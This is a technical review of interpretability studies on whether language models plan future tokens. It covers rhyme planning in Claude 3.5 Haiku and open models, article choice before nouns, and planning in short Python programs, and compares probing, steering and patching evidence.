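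The subject scores warrant some caution because successive paragraphs of an article usually have related subjects. A decoder that detected only the article's overall topic would often pass, and none of the baselines rules this out.

In a further experiment, Gemma-2-9B wrote about one topic and then a very different one, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. Across 20 pairs, text decoded from tokens shortly before the blank line between the paragraphs had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 for text decoded at the blank line. The model seems to have prepared the new topic only just before starting it, although earlier activations may have held information about it that the method can't read.

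### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A successful probe doesn't show whether the model computed the information for later use (pre-caching) or for the present token (breadcrumbs). *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* tests these explanations by changing how a model is trained.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. An error at position 20 can normally change how the model computes its activations at position 5, because attention carries information from one to the other. If ℓ_j is the error at position j, and θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, the full training signal is

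Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

Myopic training keeps only the terms where j = i. The model can still read its earlier activations, but it isn't trained to make them useful to later positions. If it performs as well as a normally trained model, breadcrumbs are enough. Any shortfall, called the myopia gap, measures the benefit of pre-caching.

They first built a task that should require pre-caching. At each position n, a small two-layer model received a random number x_n and a switch z_n that was either 0 or 1, and had to output

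y_n = z_n · Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10 · x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) · x_n

The easiest approach is to compute and store the sine of each number as it arrives, even though the current output never needs it, then add up the stored values when the switch is on. With the switch on 30% of the time, normal models had an error of 0.003, adjusted for how often the switch was on. Myopic models had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. When the switch was on only 1% of the time, normal models would never need about 90% of the stored values, but their error was still only 0.096, against 1.10 for myopic models.

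The gap was much smaller on ordinary language. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had an average error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could see only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. In the Pythia models, the gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But these models had been trained normally before the experiment, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what they had learned.

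An average over ordinary text can also miss planning that occurs only in certain kinds of text. A model could prepare every rhyme in advance and hardly change its average error, because most text doesn't rhyme.

Breadcrumbs don't rule out a plan either, because they differ from pre-caching in why the model learned a computation, and planning depends on what the computation does. A model that represents "accountant" before writing "an" uses that word to choose the next token, so the representation could develop without pre-caching. Yet this is a standard example of backward planning.

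*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* adds a third reason, circuit sharing, why activations may hold information that isn't needed to predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a model that learns to compute something where it is useful may also compute it elsewhere. In one toy task, the first half of a sequence was random and the second half repeated whichever tokens had been most frequent in the first. Models tracked the most frequent token from early in the sequence, when this could not help predict the next token, and both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed to this.

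Developers can also train models to predict several tokens at once. *LightMTP* (2026) used linear probes to compare such models with ordinary ones at 1 to 20 tokens ahead. The multi-token models held more information about later tokens but often less about the next one, which suggests that preparing for later tokens can interfere with preparing for the next.

### When a readable future is not a plan

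A powerful probe can also learn to do the task itself. Given activations that contain the numbers 3 and 4, it might learn to add them and report a 7 that the model never computed. Wu, Morris and Levine guarded against this in their sine task by using linear probes. The correlation between x and sin(10x) is practically zero, so a linear probe could find the sine only if the model had already calculated it. This safeguard is much harder to arrange for natural text, where almost everything is correlated with everything else.

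Ma and Rui had three models continue passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and trained linear probes on 1,000 of the continuations to predict upcoming tokens from the models' activations. The probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better at any layer than a baseline based only on how common each word was.

Exact words that far ahead therefore aren't usually easy to read from a model's activations. If a probe finds them in a particular kind of text, as Ma and Rui's did in rhyming couplets, we need to explain how that text differs from ordinary prose. The control doesn't prove that the information is absent from ordinary prose, since probes with this many weights might need more than 1,000 examples to find a faint signal. It also doesn't conflict with the results on paragraphs, because a general topic is much easier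 to predict than an exact word.

Predictors that use the text itself are harder for probes to beat. Jung and colleagues predicted events in stories from a separate language model's numerical summary of the text so far. Probes on the activations predicted the next event better, but only by .04 to .09 on a measure of precision that runs from 0 to 1. The summaries may have missed information in the text, so a better text-based predictor could reduce even this advantage.

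Even information that is definitely present in the activations may have little influence on what the model writes, as Hanna and Ameisen found when they patched the activations that predict the story animals. They tested only one of Dong and colleagues' six properties, so their result doesn't show whether the activations that predict length or the chosen answer have more influence.

Jung and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tried to steer stories towards or away from changes in characters' relationships. Gemma-4-31B had the most readable activations of their four models, but adding the probe's direction did not let the researchers control its stories. The same method worked in OLMo-3.1-32B at high strengths, with some loss of quality. Because they added the direction at every token, this shows that the direction can influence story events, but not that the model had stored a plan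 in it beforehand.

### The case for decoding

Pochinkov and colleagues defend a definition of planning that needs no such intervention. On their definition, a model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if information about text at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. This lets researchers test for planning without first settling how it works or what "planning" means for a machine. They acknowledge that a complex probe might infer a plan that isn't there, and that a failed probe doesn't rule one out. A more serious objection is that a model counting in twos would meet the definition, because its upcoming numbers can be decoded before it writes them.

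The defence is stronger for their method of copying activations, which uses the language model itself to decode them, so no newly trained probe can supply the answer. If the altered run produces text about the right subject, the copied activations must contain enough information to produce it. But the original run had access to the prompt at every token and may have relied on that instead, so the experiment shows that the activations can cause the model to produce text about the subject, not that they did so in the original run.

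Prediction is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants to stop a harmful answer before it appears needs an accurate warning, whatever role the signal plays inside the model. Dong and colleagues suggest using probes to predict how much computing an answer will need, or to catch a likely mistake early. A probe reading the activations only has to predict the answer more accurately, or with less computing, than another program reading the same text.

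Probes can also help when an intervention misses a plan because the model stores it at several positions. A probe could find each copy, and researchers could then replace all the copies at once. Without the probe, they would have little reason to try this.

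## Does a model choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

Researchers have done more with rhyme than with any other task to connect what they can read in a model's activations with what those activations cause. A couplet fixes roughly where the second rhyme comes and how it must sound, but leaves the rest of the line free, so a model that planned ahead would have a specific target. In the best-known experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues reported that the model had represented "rabbit" before it wrote "His". Studies of open models have since confirmed some parts of this account and contradicted others.

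### Tracing a word back to its causes

To find out which activations had led to "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues used transcoder features, which stand in for the work of a model's MLPs. The simplest kind of transcoder, which Hanna and Ameisen applied to Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, consists of two equations:

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, f sets negative values to zero, and z lists how active each feature is. Training makes the second equation as accurate as possible while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the residual stream. To suppress or strengthen a feature, a researcher changes its entry in z, giving z′, and adds W_dec · (z′ − z) to the MLP's real output. The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. The transcoder for Claude was cross-layer, meaning a feature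 reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones.

The next step is to work out how the features affect one another. Researchers put the transcoder in the place of the MLPs and add a correction wherever its output differs from the real one. They also hold fixed where each attention head looks on this particular prompt. Every feature's direct effect on later features then becomes a matter of multiplication and addition:

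contribution of feature s to feature t = z_s · (d_s · J · e_t)

In this formula, z_s is the activity of s, d_s is the direction it writes, and e_t is the direction that t responds to. J describes how the fixed attention heads and the residual stream carry information from s to t. The features and their contributions form an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt to a chosen output word. A full graph has thousands of features, so researchers discard those with little influence and group the rest by hand under labels such as "rabbit".

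An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. The corrections have no interpretation. The researchers also fix the attention patterns, so the graph cannot show why a head attended to particular tokens. This limits research on planning, because attention would carry a plan forward to later tokens. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by changing features in Claude itself.

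### A rabbit at the line break

The researchers traced the graph back from the word "rabbit" and found that much of the computation behind it happened at the line break, before the second line began. Features on the token "it" activated features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et", which activated features for two words that would complete the couplet, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the features that produced "rabbit" at the end of the line. Claude thus represented two candidates at once, though the graph does not show it working out where each would lead.

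A second graph, for the word "like", connected the same "rabbit" features to features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. This is the most direct evidence of backward planning in any of the couplet studies, because words outside the rhyme changed to fit the new ending.

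The researchers also tested where these features have their effect. They steered against "rabbit" and "habit" and towards "green" at one token of the prompt at a time, using a "green" feature they had found in another poem. The final word changed only when they steered at the line break. This does not rule out a role for "it", the last word of the first line, because the graph starts from that word and the researchers steered the features for whole words, not those for the sound. Maar and colleagues point out that the study did not analyse the activations on that last word.

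To test whether the result held more widely, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", Claude originally ended the next line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of their listed successes ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

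Neither line rhymes with "light" because the injected word overrode the rhyme. The 70% therefore measures how strongly the line break can control the ending, not how often Claude plans when left alone. The evidence for how often it plans is much weaker, since the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, their dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words, or Claude may sometimes have improvised.

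### Changing the rhyme from the first line

Neither Claude nor the transcoder is public, so later researchers turned to open models and mostly to simpler methods. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and the Qwen families. For a pair of rhymes such as "-ing" and "-ight", their steering vector was

s = 1.5 · (mean of h over lines ending in "-ight" − mean of h over lines ending in "-ing")

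where h is the activation at one layer and one token position. They took the averages over 85 first lines per rhyme and steered new lines at one of two positions, the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. All but the weakest rhymers produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. The results were consistent enough across ten rhyme sounds that Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, and they report it in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

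Other methods show the same basic effect. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the last word's activations, at all layers, from one run into the other. In the largest model from each of three families, at least 75% of the completed couplets then used the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen steered models using features for sounds. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added those of another rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The largest model they steered, Qwen-3 14B, produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, it rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

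These experiments share a weakness as evidence for planning, because they may produce the same result whether the model chose its rhyme early or at the last moment. A poet who never thinks ahead could reach the last word of her second line, look back at the first, see "fright" and pick a word that rhymes with it. If someone had changed "fright" to "fear", she would write "near" or "appear" instead. Altering the activation on the last word of the first line may similarly change the model's record of what it has to rhyme with.

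Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models work much like this poet. Near the end of the second line, features that signal that the line is about to end become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, and attention heads bring the rhyme sound forward from there. When the researchers strengthened these features from early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon, sometimes repeatedly ("Beneath the gray lay stray"). When the researchers suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before.

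Both teams call the early representation of the rhyme forward planning, and it meets their definitions. But a rhyme sound is poor evidence that the model has chosen anything, because the word already written and the word to come share that sound.

### What the line break holds

A line break has no sound of its own, so if changing the model's activation there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position before starting the second line. This is better evidence of preparation, but it is much rarer.

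Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two model sizes, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui found a similar result when they patched 14 models, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the line break's activation at layer 33 from a run with a different rhyme produced that rhyme in 63% of couplets, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because they used only five pairs of prompts. Patching all layers at once produced the new rhyme in 67% of couplets in Gemma-3-27B, but in no more than 7% in any other model.

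In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the activation at the line break made almost no difference to the rhyme. The probe results alone would have suggested otherwise, because the coming rhyme was also readable there, much better than at the first word of the second line. The models presumably took the rhyme information from the last word of the first line and didn't use the copy at the line break.

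In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui also traced how the rhyme information reaches the line break. Changing the last word's activation redirected the rhyme up to about layer 30. After that, changing it had much less effect, and changing the activation at the line break had more. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 seem responsible for most of this transfer. The researchers first ran the model with only the last word's activation changed and recorded what these heads wrote at the line break. They then inserted those recordings into an otherwise normal run. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of couplets, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Patching any single head or sets of randomly chosen heads had no measurable effect.

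Gemma-3-27B can use either the last word of the first line or the line break to produce its rhyme. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to one of them, the model could still rhyme, but blocking attention to both largely prevented it. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads read from both tokens while the model writes the second line. Replacing the output of these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in the four couplets the researchers examined.

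These models may store a word there, as Claude does, or only a sound. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so their result would be the same either way. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that fires on words rhyming with "night". It also fires at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when the model has nothing left to rhyme, which suggests that it stores a sound. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond to the line break in this way, which fits the fact that steering failed in that model.

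A further experiment by Maar and colleagues does suggest that models plan particular words, not only a rhyme sound. They steered between "night" and "light" after a first line that ended in "tight". Both words fit the rhyme, so a stored sound alone could not explain a shift from one to the other. Steering at the line break changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They tested only one line, and built the steering vector from a few first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other. The vector may therefore have carried a subject, such as an evening scene, as well as or instead of the word. Even so, this is the closest result to the "rabbit" finding so far in an open model.

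Small models show nothing comparable. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally claimed to have reproduced Claude's planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, the model had to finish the line "And found a hidden passage", and injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 46%. But the injection worked only at the final token of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. A corrected version in July 2026 acknowledged that Claude's planning site was elsewhere, at the line break, and that injecting the feature at the line break had no effect. An intervention right before the rhyme only has to influence the next token, so it could work even if the model improvises its rhymes.

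A model with one word left to write arguably has nothing to plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) therefore ended the prompt at the line break and had four combinations of small models and transcoders compose the whole line. With one Gemma transcoder, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the injected word but still ends in the poem's original rhyme. Across all 8,640 lines in all conditions, steering at the line break never reliably redirected the rhyme.

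The choice of features could explain this failure. Jacopin had selected them by the words they promote, so they may have meant something like "write this word now". Lindsey and colleagues had found theirs by tracing back from a completed rhyme, which favours features that influence words further ahead. But Jacopin then tried a method that requires no features, patching the entire activation at the line break in Gemma 2 2B with the one from a poem that differed only in the word to rhyme with. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemma 2 2B matched the original rhyme in only about 28% of lines, but if a plan at the line break had produced even a modest share of those rhymes, the patch should have had a visible effect.

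### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

A poet who chooses the rhyme only at the end of the line has no reason to start the line differently for "fear" than for "fright". Backward planning, in which the rhyme shapes the words before it, is therefore the better test of whether a model planned, wherever it stores the rhyme. The studies tested for it in different ways and, unsurprisingly, got different answers.

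Maar and colleagues used their regeneration test, which hides the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model supply the missing word. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, the model should supply "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick". All 23 models supplied the right rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhyme sounds appeared. Models supplied the new rhyme for steered lines about as often as they supplied the original rhyme for ordinary lines. In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Few words other than "light" would fit after "bathed in a golden".

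A subject shared by both lines could produce some of this effect without planning. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to lead to a second line about the sky, and lines about the sky often end in "light". The steered lines partly control for this because they follow the same first line. But the steering vector comes from lines that end in words such as "night" and "bright", so it could also carry some of their subject matter. For some rhymes, a single word was too common in the training lines, so Maar and colleagues replaced those lines to reduce this risk.

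Hanna and Ameisen ran a stricter test. They took a model's original second line and one it wrote while being steered towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word of each. They then had the model complete both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often with that line, but it was about equally successful with both. When they gave the model the steered line without steering it, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They concluded that the Qwen-3 models do little backward planning in couplets, although the results for the two largest models leaned slightly towards planning.

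The two results are compatible if the earlier words help only a little. In the regeneration test, those words are almost the only clue to the rhyme, so even a small contribution can lift the result above chance. In the Qwen-3 test, the first line is still in the context and the steering is still pushing towards the new rhyme, so the same contribution could easily go undetected. But the success rates were well below 100%, so a large effect could still have shown up. The steering was also less complete, as Hanna and Ameisen say their rule missed many sound features, and a line written under two competing rhymes might not prepare well for either.

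The steered Qwen-3 lines differed from the originals before the final word. In the 8B and 14B models, they diverged sooner than lines that the researchers had sampled again at random. This is weak evidence on its own, because a large change to a model's activations can alter its wording without making the new words fit the new ending.

It also matters how early in the line the model starts to prepare. The regeneration test removes only the last word, so a model that started two or three words from the end would pass. Both teams' work on mechanisms suggests that such a late start is common. The two heads in Gemma2 9B attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but mostly affect the output near the end of the second. In a minority of Qwen-3 14B couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night".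 They also strengthened such features while models continued ordinary children's stories. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even with the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had earlier words adapted to it.

Nainani and colleagues applied the strictest test, using the carrot couplet. Gemma-2-2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no group of features at any earlier token that both encoded a later word and influenced the words leading up to it. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the end, where they combined cues from fragments of sound and from expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab". The researchers call this improvisation, and the line reads that way too, since "crunchy" leads the reader to expect a food.

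Their test looks for features that represent a future word, so a stored rhyme sound would not count as a plan. It also uses only one poem and relies on a dictionary trained on a slightly different version of the model. The result is therefore fair evidence that Gemma-2-2B did not choose "habit" early in this couplet, but it does not contradict the finding that small models store the rhyme.

### Why the studies disagree

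Much of the disagreement disappears when the results for the rhyme and for the earlier words are set side by side.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Effect on the rhyme | Effect on earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the line break | Line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases | Changed to suit the new word |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Average activation at the last word or line break | Changed from the last word in all models, from the line break mainly in two sizes of Gemma | Made the rhyme likelier than chance |
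| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Groups of word features at each step | No early effect | None found |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Sound features at the end of the first line | New rhyme in about 40% of lines in the 14B model | Changed, but gave the new rhyme little help |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Whole activation at the last word or line break | Changed from the last word in most models, from the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
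| Jacopin (September) | Four open models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Word features at the line break, and the whole activation in one model | No reliable change | Injected word usually opened the line in two models |

Findings on where the rhyme can be changed hardly conflict. The two studies that tested Gemma-3-27B at the line break both found an effect, using different methods. The studies that tested small models there found little or nothing. Researchers disagree more sharply over whether to call a stored rhyme a plan, a question that depends on definitions more than on data.

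Size explains some of the remaining differences. Jacopin describes Claude 3.5 Haiku as a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models he tested, and in the Qwen-3 family only the larger models showed signs of adapting a line to its ending. But size cannot explain all of them, because the line break matters in Gemma2 9B and not in Llama-3.1-70B. The way a model divides text into tokens might also play a part. Qwen and Llama merge the comma and the line break into one token, while Gemma keeps them apart and so has a separate token in which to store the rhyme. But Gemma-3-12B also keeps them apart, and patching its line break had no effect. Differences in training may be responsible, but these experiments do not identify them.

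The choice of tools matters most when an experiment finds no effect. In one of the small models, Jacopin replaced the injected feature with another for the same rhyme, and the effect on the target word rose from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The best steering strength varied by a factor of 25 between models and transcoders, and Lindsey and colleagues did not report the strength they used in their position test. Failing to steer a model with a few chosen features is therefore weak evidence against a plan. The evidence is stronger when patching the whole activation changes nothing, though this test could still miss a plan that the model also holds at another token.

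Successful interventions also call for some caution. Ma and Rui note that an inserted representation might influence the output even if the model would not normally rely on it. Suppressing a representation that is already active avoids this problem, so the change from "a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit" is stronger evidence of planning than the poems Claude ended in "green".

### Which claims survive

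The evidence supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit" before writing the line, but it shows such planning in only some of one model's poems. A stored rhyme sound alone would not explain the result, because "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme but led to different lines. The main reservation is that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment.

The claim that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters is true only in a limited sense. Nearly all the models tested keep a representation of the rhyme that controls a word several tokens later, and the regeneration test suggests that the words just before the rhyme often make it more likely. A model could produce both results without choosing a word before it starts the line. The line break serves as a planning site in Claude and two sizes of Gemma but not in models generally, and in the Gemma models it may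 hold little more than the sound of the rhyme.

These results also don't establish that small models only improvise. The experiments that found no plan in them examined one poem in detail and otherwise looked mainly at the line break, but most models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A model could choose its own rhyming word there too. Replacing the whole activation can't isolate that choice, because it changes the required sound as well. Swapping two words with the same rhyme, as in the "night" and "light" experiment, would distinguish a chosen word from a remembered sound, but none of these studies reports doing this at the last word of the first line.

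## Do models plan ahead in ordinary sentences and code?

A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" has either guessed or already has some information about "accountant". This is a cleaner test of planning than rhyme because nothing in the sentence gives the sound of the noun, whereas the first line of a couplet gives the sound of the rhyme. However, it only tests planning one word ahead, a much shorter distance than in a couplet.

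### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models three tasks of this kind. In the first, the models completed 458 descriptions of professions and objects. In the second, they finished 360 short subtraction stories, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which require "is" or "are" before the number. The third used 411 Spanish descriptions whose answers take "el" or "la".

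In each task one form is more common, so a model can do fairly well by always choosing it. Cases that require the less common form are therefore a better test. The table gives recall, which is how often the model chose a form when that form was required.

| Task | Common form | Less common form |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "a": above 0.8 at every size | "an": never chosen at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B, above 0.8 at 14B |
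| "is" or "are" | "are": high at every size | "is": very low at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| "el" or "la" | "el": high but not perfect | "la": improves with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

The small models could do the subtraction. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, they still gave the right number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". When the models chose the verb themselves, they either had not yet worked out the number or did not use it.

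Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that were active at the word "is" and represented the upcoming noun. A feature counted if it promoted the noun or its first few letters, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote articles, which in turn raised the score of "an".

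When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Removing random features also did some harm occasionally, but strengthening random features did not help. Since almost any damage can spoil an answer, the improvement from strengthening the noun features is stronger evidence than the harm from removing them, because correcting an answer probably requires the right information.

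Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that required "a". The models seem to use "a" by default and need the noun mainly to switch to "an", so a correct "a" is not evidence of a plan.

When the 4B and 8B models got "an" wrong, they had far fewer active noun features than when they got it right, but the 14B model had many in both cases. Larger models may succeed partly because they more reliably represent the noun in time to choose the article. In Spanish, the researchers found few such features, and changing them had little effect. These features responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 is not very good at Spanish.

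### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

A sceptic could say that the model stores "an accountant" as a single item that takes several tokens to write. Writing "an" would then be no more evidence of planning than writing the start of a long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that their interventions also worked in the subtraction stories, where the model is much less likely to store "is 1" as a unit.

They found something similar in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "two loaves of bread". In ten sentences, they suppressed the features for the expected noun and activated those for a noun from another sentence. The smallest model switched to the other noun's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the largest did so in 52%.

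Another possible explanation is that the direction for "accountant" resembles the direction for "an", so that strengthening one directly raises the score of the other. To test this, the researchers repeated their interventions while holding all the model's other features fixed. Removing the noun features now did much less harm, and strengthening them made the correct article less likely as often as it made it more likely. The noun features must therefore act largely through other features. This rules out resemblance alone as the explanation, but the model could still be retrieving a stored phrase in several steps.

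Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence about stored phrases. They strengthened the noun features while models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If the features had represented the whole phrase, the models should have written the article too.

The model seems to plan here, but only one word ahead, and it uses only one property of that word, such as its first sound or whether it is singular.

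### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues ran a related experiment on the 23 models they had tested on rhyme. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale", and wrote 13 questions suggesting each noun. They computed steering vectors from these questions the same way they had from lines of verse. They then compared adding each vector at the last word, the question mark and the following line break, and used the position that worked best. This was usually the last word, but it was the question mark for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

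In every model, steering towards a noun made both that noun and the matching article more common in the answers. The effect was weaker when the question strongly suggested the other noun. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme contributed little to these answers, so the model seems to have separate mechanisms for rhyming and for answering these questions.

As with rhyme, changing the end of the question may change how the model interprets the question. The model could then find the answer only when it starts to reply. The shift in articles shows that the noun influences the word before it, but not that the model chose the noun while reading the question.

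The researchers also tried a harder task on Gemma3 27B, with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The model had to continue "Now there". Without steering, it chose the right verb and number at least 97% of the time. They then steered the model at the question mark, using ten test questions for each answer.

| Steering | Verb changed to match | Number changed to match |
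|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| From 3 to 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

Steering from 1 to 3 often produced "are" but never "3". The model can evidently choose a plural verb without representing the new number, perhaps because it represents only that several things are left. Steering from 3 to 1 rarely worked, but it could change both the verb and the number. On the question about keys, the model wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time.

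Maar and colleagues checked whether the new verb alone could have caused the new number. They added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". They conclude that the steering vector sometimes carries the planned answer itself. This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it may come largely from one question. If the question about keys was among the ten tested, it alone would account for nearly all of the 9.4%.

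### Looking for plans in short programs

Code seems to require more foresight than an article does, because an early choice of function or variable can constrain several lines. Nainani and colleagues applied their test for planning to 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had solved, taken from the 974 in Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP).

One task was to sort a list of pairs, such as ('English', 88), by the second value. The model had written `return sorted(marks` and continued with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` means the second value. Without the part after the comma, Python would sort by the first value. The procedure tested whether the model wrote the comma because it was already going to write "1".

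1. It first looked for the features responsible for the comma. Removing each feature separately would take too long, so it estimated the effect from how sensitive the prediction was to that feature:

   effect of removal ≈ −(a / 10) · Σ_{k=1}^{10} m′((1 − k/10) · a)

Here a is the feature's activity, m is the probability of the comma, and m′ is the rate at which m changes with the feature's activity. The procedure kept the smallest set of features that could recover at least 60% of the prediction. From that set, it kept only features that promote a token the model writes later. One of these, active at the word "sorted", promoted "1" more than any other token. The procedure then suppressed the features promoting "1" and let the model continue. The model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and never wrote "1", and the new program failed its tests. Finally, the procedure worked backwards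 to find the earliest feature whose suppression still removed "1", which was the one at "sorted", three tokens before the comma.

Across the 60 tasks, the procedure found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. Gemma could switch between the two within a task, even from one token to the next. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when it switched. One of the "can't say" cases involved a feature for "for", a word already in the prompt. In another case, suppressing a feature for the minus sign made the model write line after line of quotation marks.

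### A plan or a damaged computation?

Discarding nonsensical output filters out the most obvious cases of damage, but a damaged model can also write something sensible. In the sorting example, closing the bracket meets every condition for influence on later tokens, because it changes the next token and removes the rest of the line, including the "1". Anything that made the model close the bracket early would have had the same result.

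The feature is also in the model's first layer, so little computation has happened by then to determine what the program needs. It may only reflect that `x[1]` often follows `sorted` in Python code. Asking for a sort by the third value would help to test this, because a feature that represents the plan should then promote "2" instead of "1".

A second, more troubling example shows that the criteria can label something a plan when it is not one. The task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The procedure found a plan for the "2" in this formula and traced it back to a feature at the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But the model cannot attend to later words, so its activations at "find" would be identical for any task that began with the same words. The feature therefore cannot have been a plan for this formula, even though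 suppressing it made the model write a different, incorrect program.

The most convincing case comes from a task to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Just before the model wrote `digits.sort()`, a feature in layer 17 promoted "sort". The model had read the whole task, and when the researchers suppressed this feature, it switched to a different approach and wrote a complete program that returned the largest single digit. The model still planned only a few tokens ahead, not much further than in the "an accountant" example.

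Suppression would be better evidence with the controls that Hanna and Ameisen used, such as changing random features and strengthening the planned word when the model fails. Nainani and colleagues report no random-feature comparison for their code tasks, so it is hard to say how many of the 13 plans would pass that test.

### What instruction tuning changes

Developers usually follow basic training with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond usefully to requests. Nainani and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma-2-2B the same 24 tasks. The base model solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned.

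The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but planning may not explain it. The researchers selected tasks that the tuned model could solve, which guaranteed its perfect score. The tasks that involved planning may also have been harder in other ways.

The base model's mistakes are more informative. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote a wrong formula containing the minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. Random damage would rarely fix a program, but suppressing the minus sign also makes the model less likely to write one. On the task with digits, the base model had features for "max" and never sorted the list. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning helps a model choose between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

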